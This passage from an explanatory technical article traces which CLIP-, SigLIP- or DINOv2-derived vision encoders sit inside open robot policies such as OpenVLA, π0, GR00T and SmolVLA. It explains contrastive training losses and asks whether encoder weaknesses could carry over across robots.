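# Shared vision encoders in robot policies: whether CLIP and SigLIP weaknesses recur across robots

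## What does a vision encoder do inside a robot policy?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns a camera image into a list of feature vectors (rows of numbers) for the rest of a model to use. In a robot, that model is a policy, a trained model that chooses the robot's actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. VLA developers usually start with a vision encoder checkpoint, a saved set of weights, that another group trained on images from the web. The usual choices are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and SigLIP, which Google released in 2023. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls adopting such encoders standard practice.

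Robots from different makers that share an encoder might fail in the same way and on the same occasions. To find out whether they do, we need to separate findings about encoders alone from findings about whole policies, because a policy adds a good deal of processing after the encoder.

### From a camera frame to a motor command

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists three main parts of a VLA: a vision encoder, a language model, and an action decoder (often called an action head). A small network called a projector connects the encoder to the language model. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a convenient example to follow, a 7-billion-parameter VLA with public weights from Stanford, Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and others.

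Software first resizes the camera frame to 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of squares. It divides the frame into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 squares, each 14 pixels on a side. It turns each square's 588 colour values (14 × 14 × 3) into a vector and adds a code for the square's position. Many layers of attention then update each vector with information from the others. The encoder outputs 256 vectors, one per square, called patch tokens.

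Through attention, the token for the square with a mug's handle also carries information about the rest of the scene. It still corresponds to one place in the image, and the grid is coarse. If the frame covers 60 centimetres of table, each square covers a little under 4, and a screw head fills only a small part of one. A frame with more pixels gives a finer grid, but OpenVLA reports that 384-pixel frames tripled training time and made no difference in its robot evaluations, so the model uses 224-pixel frames.

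Next comes the projector. A language model has a vector for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, and the projector maps each patch token to a vector of that same length. The language model then receives the image vectors and the instruction's vectors as one sequence. Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, describe the vision-language model (VLM) on which OpenVLA builds, a VLM being a vision encoder joined to a language model and trained to answer in text about images. They write the whole arrangement in one line:

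$$u = \mathrm{LM}\big([\,F(V(\text{image}))\,;\ \mathrm{embed}(\text{prompt})\,]\big)$$

Here $V$ is the vision encoder, $F$ is the projector, LM is the language model and $u$ is the output text. The semicolon means the two lists of vectors are joined end to end.

Projectors are small. OpenVLA's has two layers according to the OpenVLA paper, but three according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a follow-up that speeds up OpenVLA. PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM from Google that several robot policies build on, uses a single linear layer. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) found no clear advantage in more complicated projectors.

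The last step turns the language model's output into movement, and designs differ most at this step. OpenVLA reuses the language model's vocabulary to represent actions. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. For each number, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, which replace the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary. The model outputs seven tokens per action, and software converts them back into numbers, about six times a second on a consumer graphics card.

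The π0 policy works differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, at the company Physical Intelligence, added to PaliGemma an "action expert", a separate set of 300 million weights that produces continuous values by flow matching. The procedure begins with random noise in the shape of 50 future actions. The network computes a direction in which to shift all the values, the program takes a small step that way, and after ten such steps the noise has become a usable movement:

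$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\; v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

$A^{\tau}$ is the partly formed chunk of actions, $v$ is the network's direction, and $o$ is the observation, which consists of two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. This allows control at up to 50 commands a second. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* adopts a third option, a four-layer network that outputs the numbers directly.

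In all these designs, only the encoder receives the pixels. If its patch tokens omit something, the language model and the action head cannot recover it from that frame, though another camera, the joint angles or the next frame may still supply it.

### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP and SigLIP both learned from web images paired with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million such pairs for CLIP. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. The easier task of matching each image to its whole caption was far more efficient. This method is called contrastive training, because the model learns to score matching image-caption pairs above mismatched ones.

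It needs two networks, one for images and one for text. Each outputs a single vector, scaled to length one, so that the product of an image vector and a caption vector measures how closely they point the same way (their cosine similarity, at most 1). A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings, of which $N$ are right. CLIP's batch held 32,768 pairs. Write $x_i$ for the vector of image $i$, $y_i$ for the vector of its caption, and $t$ for a learned number that stretches the similarities. CLIP's softmax loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

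$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The left fraction is the probability of matching image $i$ to its own caption, out of all captions in the batch. The right fraction is the probability of matching caption $i$ to its own image, out of all the images.

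SigLIP drops the competition within the batch. In the sigmoid loss of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, every pairing is a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together and −1 if they don't, and $b$ is a learned bias. (This version follows the paper's pseudocode. The typeset equation there has the opposite sign on $b$, which does not fit the starting value of −10 that the authors give.)

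A batch of two makes the difference concrete. Suppose the similarities are these:

| | "a red mug" | "a ripe banana" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| photo of the mug | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| photo of the banana | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With $t = 10$, the scores become 8 and 2 in the top row and 4 and 6 in the bottom row. Under CLIP's loss, the mug photo's own caption gets a probability of $e^8/(e^8+e^2)$, or 0.998, and the banana photo's own caption gets 0.881. Down the columns, each caption's own photo gets 0.982. The average of the four negative logarithms is about 0.04, close to the minimum of 0. For SigLIP, suppose training has moved $b$ to −5. The matched pairs now score 3 and 1, so the model assigns "match" probabilities of 0.953 and 0.731. The mismatched pairs score −3 and −1, so the model assigns the same two probabilities to "no match". The loss is about 0.36.

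Lowering all four similarities by 0.3 doesn't change CLIP's loss, which depends only on the gaps within a row or column. SigLIP's loss rises to about 1.42, because it compares each pair with a fixed threshold. The bias, which sets that threshold, starts at -10 because most pairings are not matches. In a batch of 32,768, a random pairing is a match about 0.003% of the time, and $\sigma(-10)$ is about 0.0045%, so the predicted probability of a match starts near the actual rate. Zhai and colleagues wanted the new loss mainly for practical reasons. It uses less memory because it needs no sum over the whole batch, and it does better than softmax at batch sizes below about 16,000, though the gap closes above that.

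For a robot, the similarity between the CLIP and SigLIP losses probably matters more than their differences. Both reward the encoder for placing a single vector for the whole image close to a single vector for the whole caption. If no other caption in the batch mentions a mug, recognizing the mug is enough to match the image to its caption. The loss then doesn't reward the encoder for recording which way the handle points, information the robot needs to position its gripper.

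### Encoders trained without captions

The same worry led Meta to train a vision encoder on images alone. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) argues that captions only approximate what an image contains, and that an encoder trained on them may never learn pixel-level information. Meta selected the 142 million training images from 1.2 billion web images by their similarity to curated collections.

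DINOv2 uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Each receives a different crop of the same image and outputs scores over a set of unnamed categories. Training adjusts the student to bring its scores $p_s$ closer to the teacher's $p_t$ by lowering $-\sum p_t \log p_s$. A second loss trains the patch tokens by hiding some image patches from the student and training it to match the teacher's output at those positions. The teacher isn't trained directly; its weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv2's training doesn't link images to words, so nothing connects its vector for a mug with the text "mug".

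DINOv3 scales up the recipe. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of encoders on ultrasound images, its largest model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, then distilled into smaller models. Long training at this scale was known to keep improving the description of the whole image while the patch tokens lost their spatial order. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) addresses this with Gram anchoring, which *GramLoop* (2026), a method built on DINOv3, explains. The similarities between all pairs of patch tokens form a square table called a Gram matrix, and training penalises the student when its matrix drifts from the one an earlier snapshot of the model produced. Individual tokens can therefore change as long as their similarities to one another stay the same. DINOv3 also offers alignment with text, added after the main training.

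### What SigLIP 2 added

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025), Google's second version of SigLIP, combines both approaches. It keeps the sigmoid loss and adds a text decoder during training. The decoder is trained to caption the image, give the coordinates of the region that a phrase describes, and describe a region from its coordinates. The last 20% of training adds two DINO-style losses. One gives the student partial crops and the teacher the full image, and the other masks half of the student's image patches. The decoder and the masking loss act directly on the patch tokens, while the original SigLIP loss reaches them only through a summary of the image.

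SigLIP 2 improves on SigLIP most in tasks that depend on location. Tschannen and colleagues trained a small decoder on top of each frozen encoder and tested it on RefCOCO, where the task is to find the object that a phrase describes. At the 400-million-parameter size (So400m), accuracy rose from 64.7% with SigLIP to 86.4% with SigLIP 2. On ImageNet photo classification, accuracy at the same size rose by about one percentage point.

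SigLIP 2 also draws a tenth of its training pairs from non-English pages. Its NaFlex variant accepts images in their original proportions but is trained without the two DINO-style losses. The standard models keep SigLIP's architecture so that users can swap in the new weights and change little else. The default image is 256 by 256 pixels, divided into 16-pixel squares, which again makes 256 tokens.

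### The pooled vector and the patch tokens

CLIP is best known as a classifier. To sort photographs, a user writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a banana", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder condenses its output for a photograph into a single vector, called the pooled vector. SigLIP does this with a small attention layer that takes a weighted mixture of the patch tokens. The photograph is assigned to the category whose text vector is closest to the pooled vector. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples.

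A VLA normally makes no such comparison. The PaliGemma and OpenVLA papers are both explicit enough to settle the point for these two models.

PaliGemma's linear layer projects "SigLIP's output tokens", which number 256 for an image at 224 pixels, 1,024 at 448 and 4,096 at 896. The model does not pool them into a single vector, which would give one token at every image size. It also omits SigLIP's text encoder, since Gemma, the language model, handles all the text. The π0 policy uses the same design and starts from PaliGemma's weights.

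OpenVLA runs the frame through SigLIP and DINOv2 in parallel. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that each encoder produces 256 patch embeddings. According to the OpenVLA paper, the model joins the two sets channel-wise, so the SigLIP and DINOv2 vectors for the same image patch become one longer vector. The language model therefore still receives 256 image tokens.

Other policies compress the image. Xu and colleagues describe several with older convolutional encoders that pass on compact features. But a policy with a CLIP-style transformer usually takes the patch tokens, while a test of CLIP as a classifier examines the pooled vector and its distance to certain text vectors. Such a test is therefore limited evidence about the policy. The tokens come from the same weights and training as the pooled vector, so they may well share its weaknesses, but researchers have to check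 this, first in the tokens and then in the robot's behavior.

### Why makers reuse encoders

Cost is the obvious reason to reuse an existing vision encoder, since few robotics groups could pay to train one as well as a robot policy. Training CLIP's largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 V100 graphics processors, or roughly 74,000 processor-hours. SigLIP 2's training processed 40 billion examples on up to 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. OpenVLA's entire robot training took 21,500 processor-hours, but on the newer A100, so the hours are not directly comparable with CLIP's.

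Money would not solve the shortage of robot data. According to the OpenVLA paper, the largest robot manipulation datasets hold between 100,000 and 1 million examples. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and SigLIP 2 on 10 billion images. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder for manipulation on 32,041 hours of first-person human video, because robot recordings at that scale do not exist. They still initialised the encoder from SigLIP 2.

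Availability is another major reason to use these encoders. Anyone can download the weights of CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and Meta released DINOv2 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, although much of the training data for these models is not public. Black and colleagues write that they chose PaliGemma because it was convenient and small enough for real-time control, and that their method would work with any VLM.

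The last reason is that contrastive encoders already provide some connection between words and regions of an image, which a robot needs when told to pick up the mug. Karamcheti and colleagues built otherwise identical VLMs on CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a conventional image classifier, and the two contrastive encoders did clearly better than the others. They caution that training on captions may not fully explain the difference, since CLIP and SigLIP also trained on sketches and diagrams that were absent from the other two encoders' training data. Combining a contrastive encoder with DINOv2 worked better still, which is why OpenVLA uses two encoders.

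### Frozen and fine-tuned

Robot training adjusts a policy's weights to reduce the loss. Developers can either freeze the vision encoder, so that only the later parts of the policy change, or fine-tune it along with the rest. Freezing saves computation and preserves what the encoder learned from the web, while fine-tuning may let it learn details that captions left out. Li and colleagues describe frozen or lightly tuned encoders as typical of VLAs. OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned both of its encoders, and suspected that the pretrained versions lacked the spatial detail needed for precise control.

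A claim that an encoder was "frozen" also needs to specify the training stage. Beyer and colleagues trained all of PaliGemma's weights, including the vision encoder's, in its main training stage, which ran over 1 billion examples. They raised the encoder's learning rate slowly so that the language model, which had not yet been trained on images, would not damage the encoder early on. A policy built on PaliGemma could therefore freeze its vision encoder throughout robot training and still have encoder weights that differ from the SigLIP checkpoint Google published.

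## Which robot policies contain which encoder?

Most of the well-known open policies contain an encoder that started as SigLIP or SigLIP 2, usually because their makers chose a VLM that included it. PaliGemma is only one such VLM. To identify a policy's encoder, we have to look up its VLM, and sometimes the older VLM that VLM was built from.

VLM developers have good reason to pick SigLIP 2. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026) connects vision encoders to Qwen language models and averages their scores on eleven visual question answering and captioning benchmarks. SigLIP 2 checkpoints take the top nine places, with averages between 53.1 and 55.0. None of the benchmarks involves a robot, and the comparison appeared after the policies below, so it can't explain their makers' choice of encoder.

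### Four degrees of sameness

Two robots that "use SigLIP" may have much or little in common, so this section defines some terms before describing the policies.

Two policies' encoders are most closely related when their weights are identical. The same camera frame, resized in the same way, then produces the same patch tokens in both, so any difference in how the robots respond to that frame must come from later parts of the policies.

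A looser relation is a common ancestor checkpoint. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights that both developers started from, and $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ for the changes that their later training made:

$$\theta_A = \theta_0 + \Delta_A,\qquad \theta_B = \theta_0 + \Delta_B$$

If both changes are small, the two encoders probably still respond similarly to most images, but if either is large, their shared origin may not matter much.

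Two encoders can also have the same architecture but different weights, because they were trained separately. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 at the 400-million-parameter size (So400m) are an example. There is no reason to expect the 300th number in a SigLIP patch token to represent the same thing as the 300th number in a SigLIP 2 patch token.

Finally, two encoders may have only similar training data in common, such as captioned web images. A weakness they share would then have to come from the data or the training method.

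The name of the model family isn't enough to determine which of these applies. Google publishes SigLIP 2 in several sizes, with separate checkpoints for different frame sizes, which perform differently. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the So400m model that divides frames into 14-pixel squares scores 37.6 on questions about text in photographs when the frames are 224 pixels wide, and 46.6 when they are 384.

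### The π policies

π0 inherited its vision encoder, the So400m version of SigLIP, from the PaliGemma VLM. When Black and colleagues describe π0's architecture, they write only of "image encoders", following what they call the standard recipe for VLMs. Readers have to consult Google's PaliGemma paper to identify the encoder.

The next version, π0.5, kept PaliGemma. With π0.6, Physical Intelligence moved to Gemma 3, a newer Google model that accepts images as well as text. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with about 5 billion parameters. The model combines the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which includes a 400-million-parameter vision encoder, with an 860-million-parameter action expert.

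Google built Gemma 3 with a tailored version of SigLIP and kept it frozen while training the language model. The encoders in π0 and π0.7 therefore share a general design and very likely derive from the same earlier encoder. This isn't certain, because "tailored" could mean a good deal of extra training, and Google prepared the Gemma 3 encoder for 896-pixel images, while π0 uses 224-pixel images.

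Physical Intelligence also changed the encoder in π0.7 to take in several past frames, compress them over time and space, and output the same number of tokens however many frames there are. A token can therefore mix information from several moments, which a π0 token cannot. Ai and colleagues also block the action expert's gradients (the signals used to adjust each weight) from flowing back into the VLM, so the flow-matching loss no longer shapes the encoder. The encoder is not frozen, because the VLM still learns by predicting the robot's actions as discrete tokens.

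A robot that runs π0.7 may use a second encoder descended from SigLIP. The policy can take subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a moment later, and a separate image generator produces them at run time. Ai and colleagues built this generator from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter ByteDance model that both interprets and generates images. BAGEL's encoder for interpreting images began as SigLIP 2.

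### From SigLIP 2 to GR00T N1.7

GR00T is NVIDIA's series of open policies for humanoid robots. N1.7, from April 2026, is an example of how a vision encoder can become hard to identify as companies build on one another's models. In the announcement, NVIDIA (2026) identifies the policy's VLM as Cosmos-Reason2-2B but doesn't mention a vision encoder.

The model card for that VLM, NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 2B*, lists a "Vision Transformer (ViT)", which is a type of network rather than a specific one. It does not mention SigLIP. According to the card, NVIDIA made the model by training Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a VLM from Alibaba, on more data without changing its architecture.

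Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2 as its vision encoder, "initialized from official pretrained checkpoints" (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Most sizes of Qwen3-VL use the So400m version. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter models use SigLIP 2 Large, which has 300 million parameters, so the encoder in N1.7 is derived from SigLIP 2 Large.

Put in order of time, the encoder passed through these hands:

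1. Google trained SigLIP 2 Large and published the weights.
2. Alibaba trained the encoder further on images of varying size and changed how it marks the position of each square. The team then froze it for a short stage that trained only the projector. After that it trained all parts of Qwen3-VL together, in three stages that add up to about 2.1 trillion tokens of text and images.
3. NVIDIA trained the finished VLM on video and robotics data to make Cosmos-Reason2-2B.
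4. NVIDIA attached an action model and trained the combination as GR00T N1.7, on about 32,000 hours of real robot and human recordings and 8,000 hours of simulation.
5. Robot developers fine-tune N1.7 for their own machines.

Alibaba also changed how the encoder connects to the language model. The projector in Qwen3-VL merges each block of four neighbouring patch tokens into one. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. OpenVLA and π0 have no such extra connections. Even if all this training had left Google's original weights unchanged, Qwen3-VL's language model would receive different information from them than π0's does.

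### A leftover description of N1.7

Some of NVIDIA's own documents seem to contradict this lineage. In a copy of the N1.7 model card on Hugging Face, the site where developers share model weights, NVIDIA lists Cosmos-Reason2-2B as the backbone. A few lines later, NVIDIA says that "a pre-trained vision transformer (SigLip2)" processes camera frames and that T5, an older text encoder from Google, processes text. *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), NVIDIA's card for a version that moves apples on a Unitree G1 humanoid, gives both accounts in adjacent paragraphs.

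They can't both be complete. Cosmos-Reason2-2B contains its own language model, which reads the instruction, so N1.7 has no use for T5.

Someone most likely copied the text from an older card. The same two sentences appear in NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B*, the card for the previous version, and they probably didn't fit that model either, since its VLM also included a language model. The N1.7 card looks unfinished in other ways too. It still has template instructions where the computing load should be, and its entry for one robot dataset repeats the link and description of another. NVIDIA has since corrected half of the passage in *GR00T-H-N1.7*, the card for a surgical version, which lists Cosmos-Reason2-2B as the encoder for both images and text and omits T5.

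The surgical card still lists SigLip2, which is correct as the encoder's origin. N1.7 does not run Google's published checkpoint, though a reader could easily conclude from the card that it does.

### Eagle or Cosmos in N1.6?

NVIDIA has also given two names for the VLM in GR00T N1.6, Cosmos and Eagle. NVIDIA's December research page, *GR00T N1.6* (2025), calls it "an internal NVIDIA Cosmos-2B VLM variant", and an NVIDIA developer article calls it a variant of Cosmos-Reason-2B. But the N1.6 model card refers readers to the paper on Eagle 2.5, another NVIDIA family of VLMs, and a later NVIDIA guide says Cosmos-Reason2-2B replaces "the Eagle backbone used in GR00T N1.6".

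The released N1.6 software loads a model called Eagle-Block2A-2B-v2, with settings that freeze the vision encoder and train the top four layers of the language model. The research page describes a "Cosmos" variant with the top four layers of the VLM unfrozen during pretraining. Two different models are unlikely to share such an unusual detail, so both names almost certainly refer to one model that has an Eagle architecture and is part of NVIDIA's Cosmos programme, though NVIDIA doesn't say so outright.

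N1.6 and N1.7 use different VLMs with similar Cosmos names. N1.7 uses Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which has the Qwen3-VL architecture and which NVIDIA released four days after the N1.6 page.

The earlier GR00T N1 (March 2025) combined Eagle with SmolLM-1.7B, a small language model from Hugging Face, and used SigLIP 2 as its vision encoder. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) describes a VLM of 2.1 billion parameters based on Eagle 2.5. The checkpoint's internal name includes both "qwen3_1_7B" and "Siglip2_400M", and those sizes add up to 2.1 billion. NVIDIA kept this VLM frozen during both pretraining and fine-tuning, and credits that change and a simpler projector for much better language following.

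### One policy on many robots

Outside developers have put N1.7 on robots with quite different bodies, and whether those robots have identical encoder weights depends mostly on one setting in the fine-tuning script.

NVIDIA turns the setting on in its example, which trains a simulated humanoid to move an apple to a plate. The command trains the vision encoder, the projector and the action model, and freezes only the language model. *GR00T N1.7 — SO101 Grab Cube*, a version for a low-cost desktop arm, was trained with the setting off, so it has the same encoder weights as NVIDIA's base checkpoint. The same is true of every other robot whose developer left the setting off.

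*GR00T N1.7-3B Z1 Grasp Vision Fine-tune (V2)* is a policy for an arm mounted on a four-legged robot. Its developer froze the encoder in the first version but trained it in the second, so that the policy could respond to the scene and not just to the instruction and joint positions. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 49 hours on one graphics card. The first version would have had the same encoder weights as the desktop arm, but the second version's weights were only derived from the same earlier model.

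*GR00T N1.7 — flatten_tshirt*, a policy for a two-armed robot that spreads out crumpled shirts, contains no backbone weights. According to its developer, it fetches the VLM Cosmos-Reason2-2B from NVIDIA's repository when it loads. If nothing overwrites those weights afterwards, the policy's encoder is identical to the one in NVIDIA's VLM.

NVIDIA's surgical version of GR00T is the furthest removed from the original's humanoids. NVIDIA trained it on 601 hours of recordings from seven platforms, including the CMR Versius surgical robot and industrial arms, and intends it for research, not patient care. A household arm, a humanoid and a surgical robot can therefore all use vision encoders derived from SigLIP 2 Large while their developers know only that they use GR00T.

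### Other open policies

OpenVLA also inherited its two encoders, SigLIP So400m and DINOv2, from a VLM, in its case a Prismatic model. π0's encoder started from the same SigLIP model, but its weights differ from OpenVLA's because it was trained as part of PaliGemma and then on a different mixture of robot data. OpenVLA can use its DINOv2 tokens where the SigLIP tokens are inadequate, while π0 has no comparable second source of visual features.

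RDT-1B, Tsinghua University's policy for two-armed robots, feeds image features from SigLIP and text features from T5 into an action model, with no VLM. The leftover text on NVIDIA's cards describes this kind of design. Both encoders are frozen, so RDT-1B contains Google's published SigLIP weights, in the version for 384-pixel frames. That makes it the most direct test among these policies of whether a finding about SigLIP carries over to a robot.

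Hugging Face's SmolVLA is small enough to run on a laptop. It builds on SmolVLM2, which uses a Base-size SigLIP encoder with less than a quarter of So400m's weights. SmolVLA's developers froze the VLM and trained the action expert. MolmoAct2, a 2026 policy from the Allen Institute for AI, builds on a VLM that pairs a SigLIP 2 encoder with a Qwen3 language model.

Several Chinese policies build on Alibaba's Qwen models, whose vision encoder depends on the version. WALL-OSS, from X Square Robot, and InternVLA-M1, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both start from Qwen2.5-VL. Alibaba trained that model's encoder from scratch, so it has no weights from SigLIP. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba switched to SigLIP 2. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 builds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and GR00T N1.7 contains the 2-billion-parameter model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the encoders in both sizes descend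 from SigLIP 2 Large. A developer who upgrades from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL can therefore adopt a SigLIP-derived encoder without intending to.

GO-1, from the Shanghai company AgiBot, is based on InternVL2.5, a VLM whose developers trained their own encoder, InternViT. Policies based on Microsoft's Florence-2, such as X-VLA from Tsinghua and FLOWER from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, contain DaViT, a different type of transformer. None of these policies use SigLIP, the dominant encoder, but their encoders' training also included contrastive learning on images and text.

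Octo is a clearer counterexample because its developers, at Berkeley and elsewhere, trained a small image network from scratch on robot recordings instead of using a pretrained vision encoder. If Octo and a SigLIP-based policy fail on the same scenes, SigLIP cannot be the whole explanation.

### The inventory

The table lists the policies whose treatment of the encoder is clearest, in order of release.

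| Policy | Maker | VLM | Vision encoder | During robot training | Where stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Octo (May 2024) | Berkeley and others | none | small network, no pretraining | trained from scratch | Octo paper |
| OpenVLA (June 2024) | Stanford, Berkeley and others | Prismatic | SigLIP and DINOv2 | fine-tuned | OpenVLA paper |
| RDT-1B (October 2024) | Tsinghua | none | SigLIP | frozen | RDT-1B paper |
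| π0 (October 2024) | Physical Intelligence | PaliGemma | SigLIP | fine-tuned with the VLM | Black and colleagues; PaliGemma paper for the encoder |
| SmolVLA (June 2025) | Hugging Face | SmolVLM2 | SigLIP | frozen | SmolVLA paper |
| GR00T N1.5 (June 2025) | NVIDIA | Eagle 2.5 | SigLIP 2 | frozen | NVIDIA; checkpoint name for the encoder |
| GR00T N1.6 (December 2025) | NVIDIA | Eagle, also called a Cosmos variant | SigLIP 2 | frozen in the released settings | NVIDIA |
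| π0.7 (April 2026) | Physical Intelligence | Gemma 3 | SigLIP, tailored by Google | fine-tuned with the VLM | Ai and colleagues; Google for the encoder |
| GR00T N1.7 (April 2026) | NVIDIA | Cosmos-Reason2-2B, from Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2, trained further by Alibaba | unclear in pretraining; NVIDIA's fine-tuning example trains it | NVIDIA; *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* for the encoder |

Grouping the policies by the checkpoint at the start of each lineage brings out the common ancestors:

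| Starting point of the encoder | Policies |
| --- | --- |
| SigLIP So400m | OpenVLA, RDT-1B, π0, π0.5; very likely π0.6 and π0.7 |
| SigLIP Base | SmolVLA |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | GR00T N1.5, MolmoAct2; probably GR00T N1 and N1.6 |
| SigLIP 2 Large | GR00T N1.7 and its fine-tuned versions, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
| Alibaba's encoder for Qwen2.5-VL | WALL-OSS, InternVLA-M1 |
| InternViT | GO-1 |
| DaViT | X-VLA, FLOWER |
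| No pretrained encoder | Octo |

Policies in the same row have encoders with a common ancestor, though this is not certain because makers often give a model's size without saying which image size it was for. Identical encoder weights are rarer and occur among robots that run the same policy with the encoder frozen, such as those whose owners fine-tuned N1.5 using NVIDIA's recipe. Nothing in the table shows that policies from different makers have identical encoder weights.

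The encoders in the first and third rows have the same architecture but different weights. For example, OpenVLA and GR00T N1.5 both use So400m encoders, but OpenVLA's comes from SigLIP and GR00T N1.5's from SigLIP 2. SmolVLA's encoder is a different size from π0's, so the two share a training method and similar data, but not weights or layer sizes. The encoders in the Alibaba, InternViT and DaViT rows also share neither weights nor layer sizes with any of the SigLIP encoders, and their training methods differ more.

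A policy's maker does not reliably indicate which encoder the policy contains. GR00T N1.5 and N1.7 come from the same company and are both documented as using "SigLIP 2", but one encoder derives from So400m and the other from Large, which Google trained separately. OpenVLA and π0 come from different organisations, although several researchers worked on both, and their SigLIP encoders are more closely related than those of the two GR00T versions. A study that treated N1.5 and N1.7 as two robots with the same encoder would be testing something much weaker than intended.

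### Policies built on video generators

Some developers have started building policies on models that generate video. In their review of earlier work, Ai and colleagues write that generalist policies more commonly start from pretrained VLMs or video models than from scratch. They cite 17 works for VLMs, five for video models and six for training from scratch. These citations aren't a full count of policies, but they are consistent with the video approach being established and still less common than the VLM approach.

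A video generator usually handles images with an autoencoder. One network, $E$, compresses the frames $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers, and a second, $D$, rebuilds the frames from it. Training mainly lowers the reconstruction error, which in its simplest form is

$$L = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

This loss does not use captions. If an autoencoder dropped the direction of a mug's handle, it would rebuild the picture wrongly and its loss would rise, whereas a contrastive encoder may drop that detail without raising its loss. But nothing in the autoencoder's loss connects the mug to the word "mug", so the generator has to learn that connection from a text encoder and captioned video.

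DreamZero, an NVIDIA policy that predicts future video and robot actions together, starts from Wan 2.1, Alibaba's open video generator. Wan uses an autoencoder for the frames, but its image-to-video version also passes the first image through a CLIP encoder to guide generation. A policy without SigLIP can therefore still contain a contrastive encoder, in this case CLIP, the one whose weaknesses researchers have studied longest.

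NVIDIA may take the GR00T series in this direction. In *Nvidia DreamZero World-Action Model (Groot N2)*, a March post to a robotics mailing list, Downing (2026) relayed the company's plan to base GR00T N2 on DreamZero and release it later in the year. This report is second-hand, and the plan could change. NVIDIA has also released Cosmos 3, a similar model. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*, one transformer analyses the scene and a second uses that analysis to produce video, descriptions or motion trajectories. The article doesn't identify the encoder in the first transformer. That transformer does the work of a VLM, so a model that generates video may still contain a SigLIP descendant. π0.7 already combines the two approaches, using a VLM for control and an image generator for subgoals.

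### What closed makers leave out

For many commercial robots, the vision encoder can't be identified from public information. Google DeepMind builds Gemini Robotics on Gemini and does not publish Gemini's vision encoder. That encoder could plausibly be related to SigLIP, which also came from Google, but Google is one of the few companies that could easily afford to train a different one.

Figure has disclosed a little more about Helix, the policy it presented for its humanoids in 2025. A 7-billion-parameter VLM interprets the scene, and a much smaller network controls the movements. Figure describes the VLM as open-weight but doesn't name it, so it could contain SigLIP, CLIP or neither. The smaller network has its own convolutional vision encoder, which Figure pretrained in simulation, so even if the VLM contains SigLIP, the robot's movements also depend on an unrelated encoder. Tesla has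 published no comparable description of the policy in its Optimus robot.

Robot makers have not published how many working robots contain a descendant of SigLIP, and the number can't be determined from partner lists or download counts. NVIDIA names 1X, Agility, Skild AI and others as adopters of its GR00T platform, but the components it mentions are tools such as its simulator and remote-control software, which a company can use while running its own policy. The page for Cosmos-Reason2-2B shows 876,652 downloads in a month, but NVIDIA also offers the model for video analytics and for sorting training data, and one developer's automated tests can download it many times.

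## How much of the pretrained encoder survives robot training?

A policy that starts from SigLIP doesn't automatically have SigLIP's weaknesses. For a flaw in the published encoder to make a robot fail, five conditions must all hold:

1. The policy's encoder weights descend from the flawed encoder.
2. Robot training leaves the flaw in place.
3. The flaw lies in features that the policy reads, usually the patch tokens.
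4. The action head passes the error on to the movement.
5. The robot meets the trigger, such as a printed word or an unusual texture, while it works.

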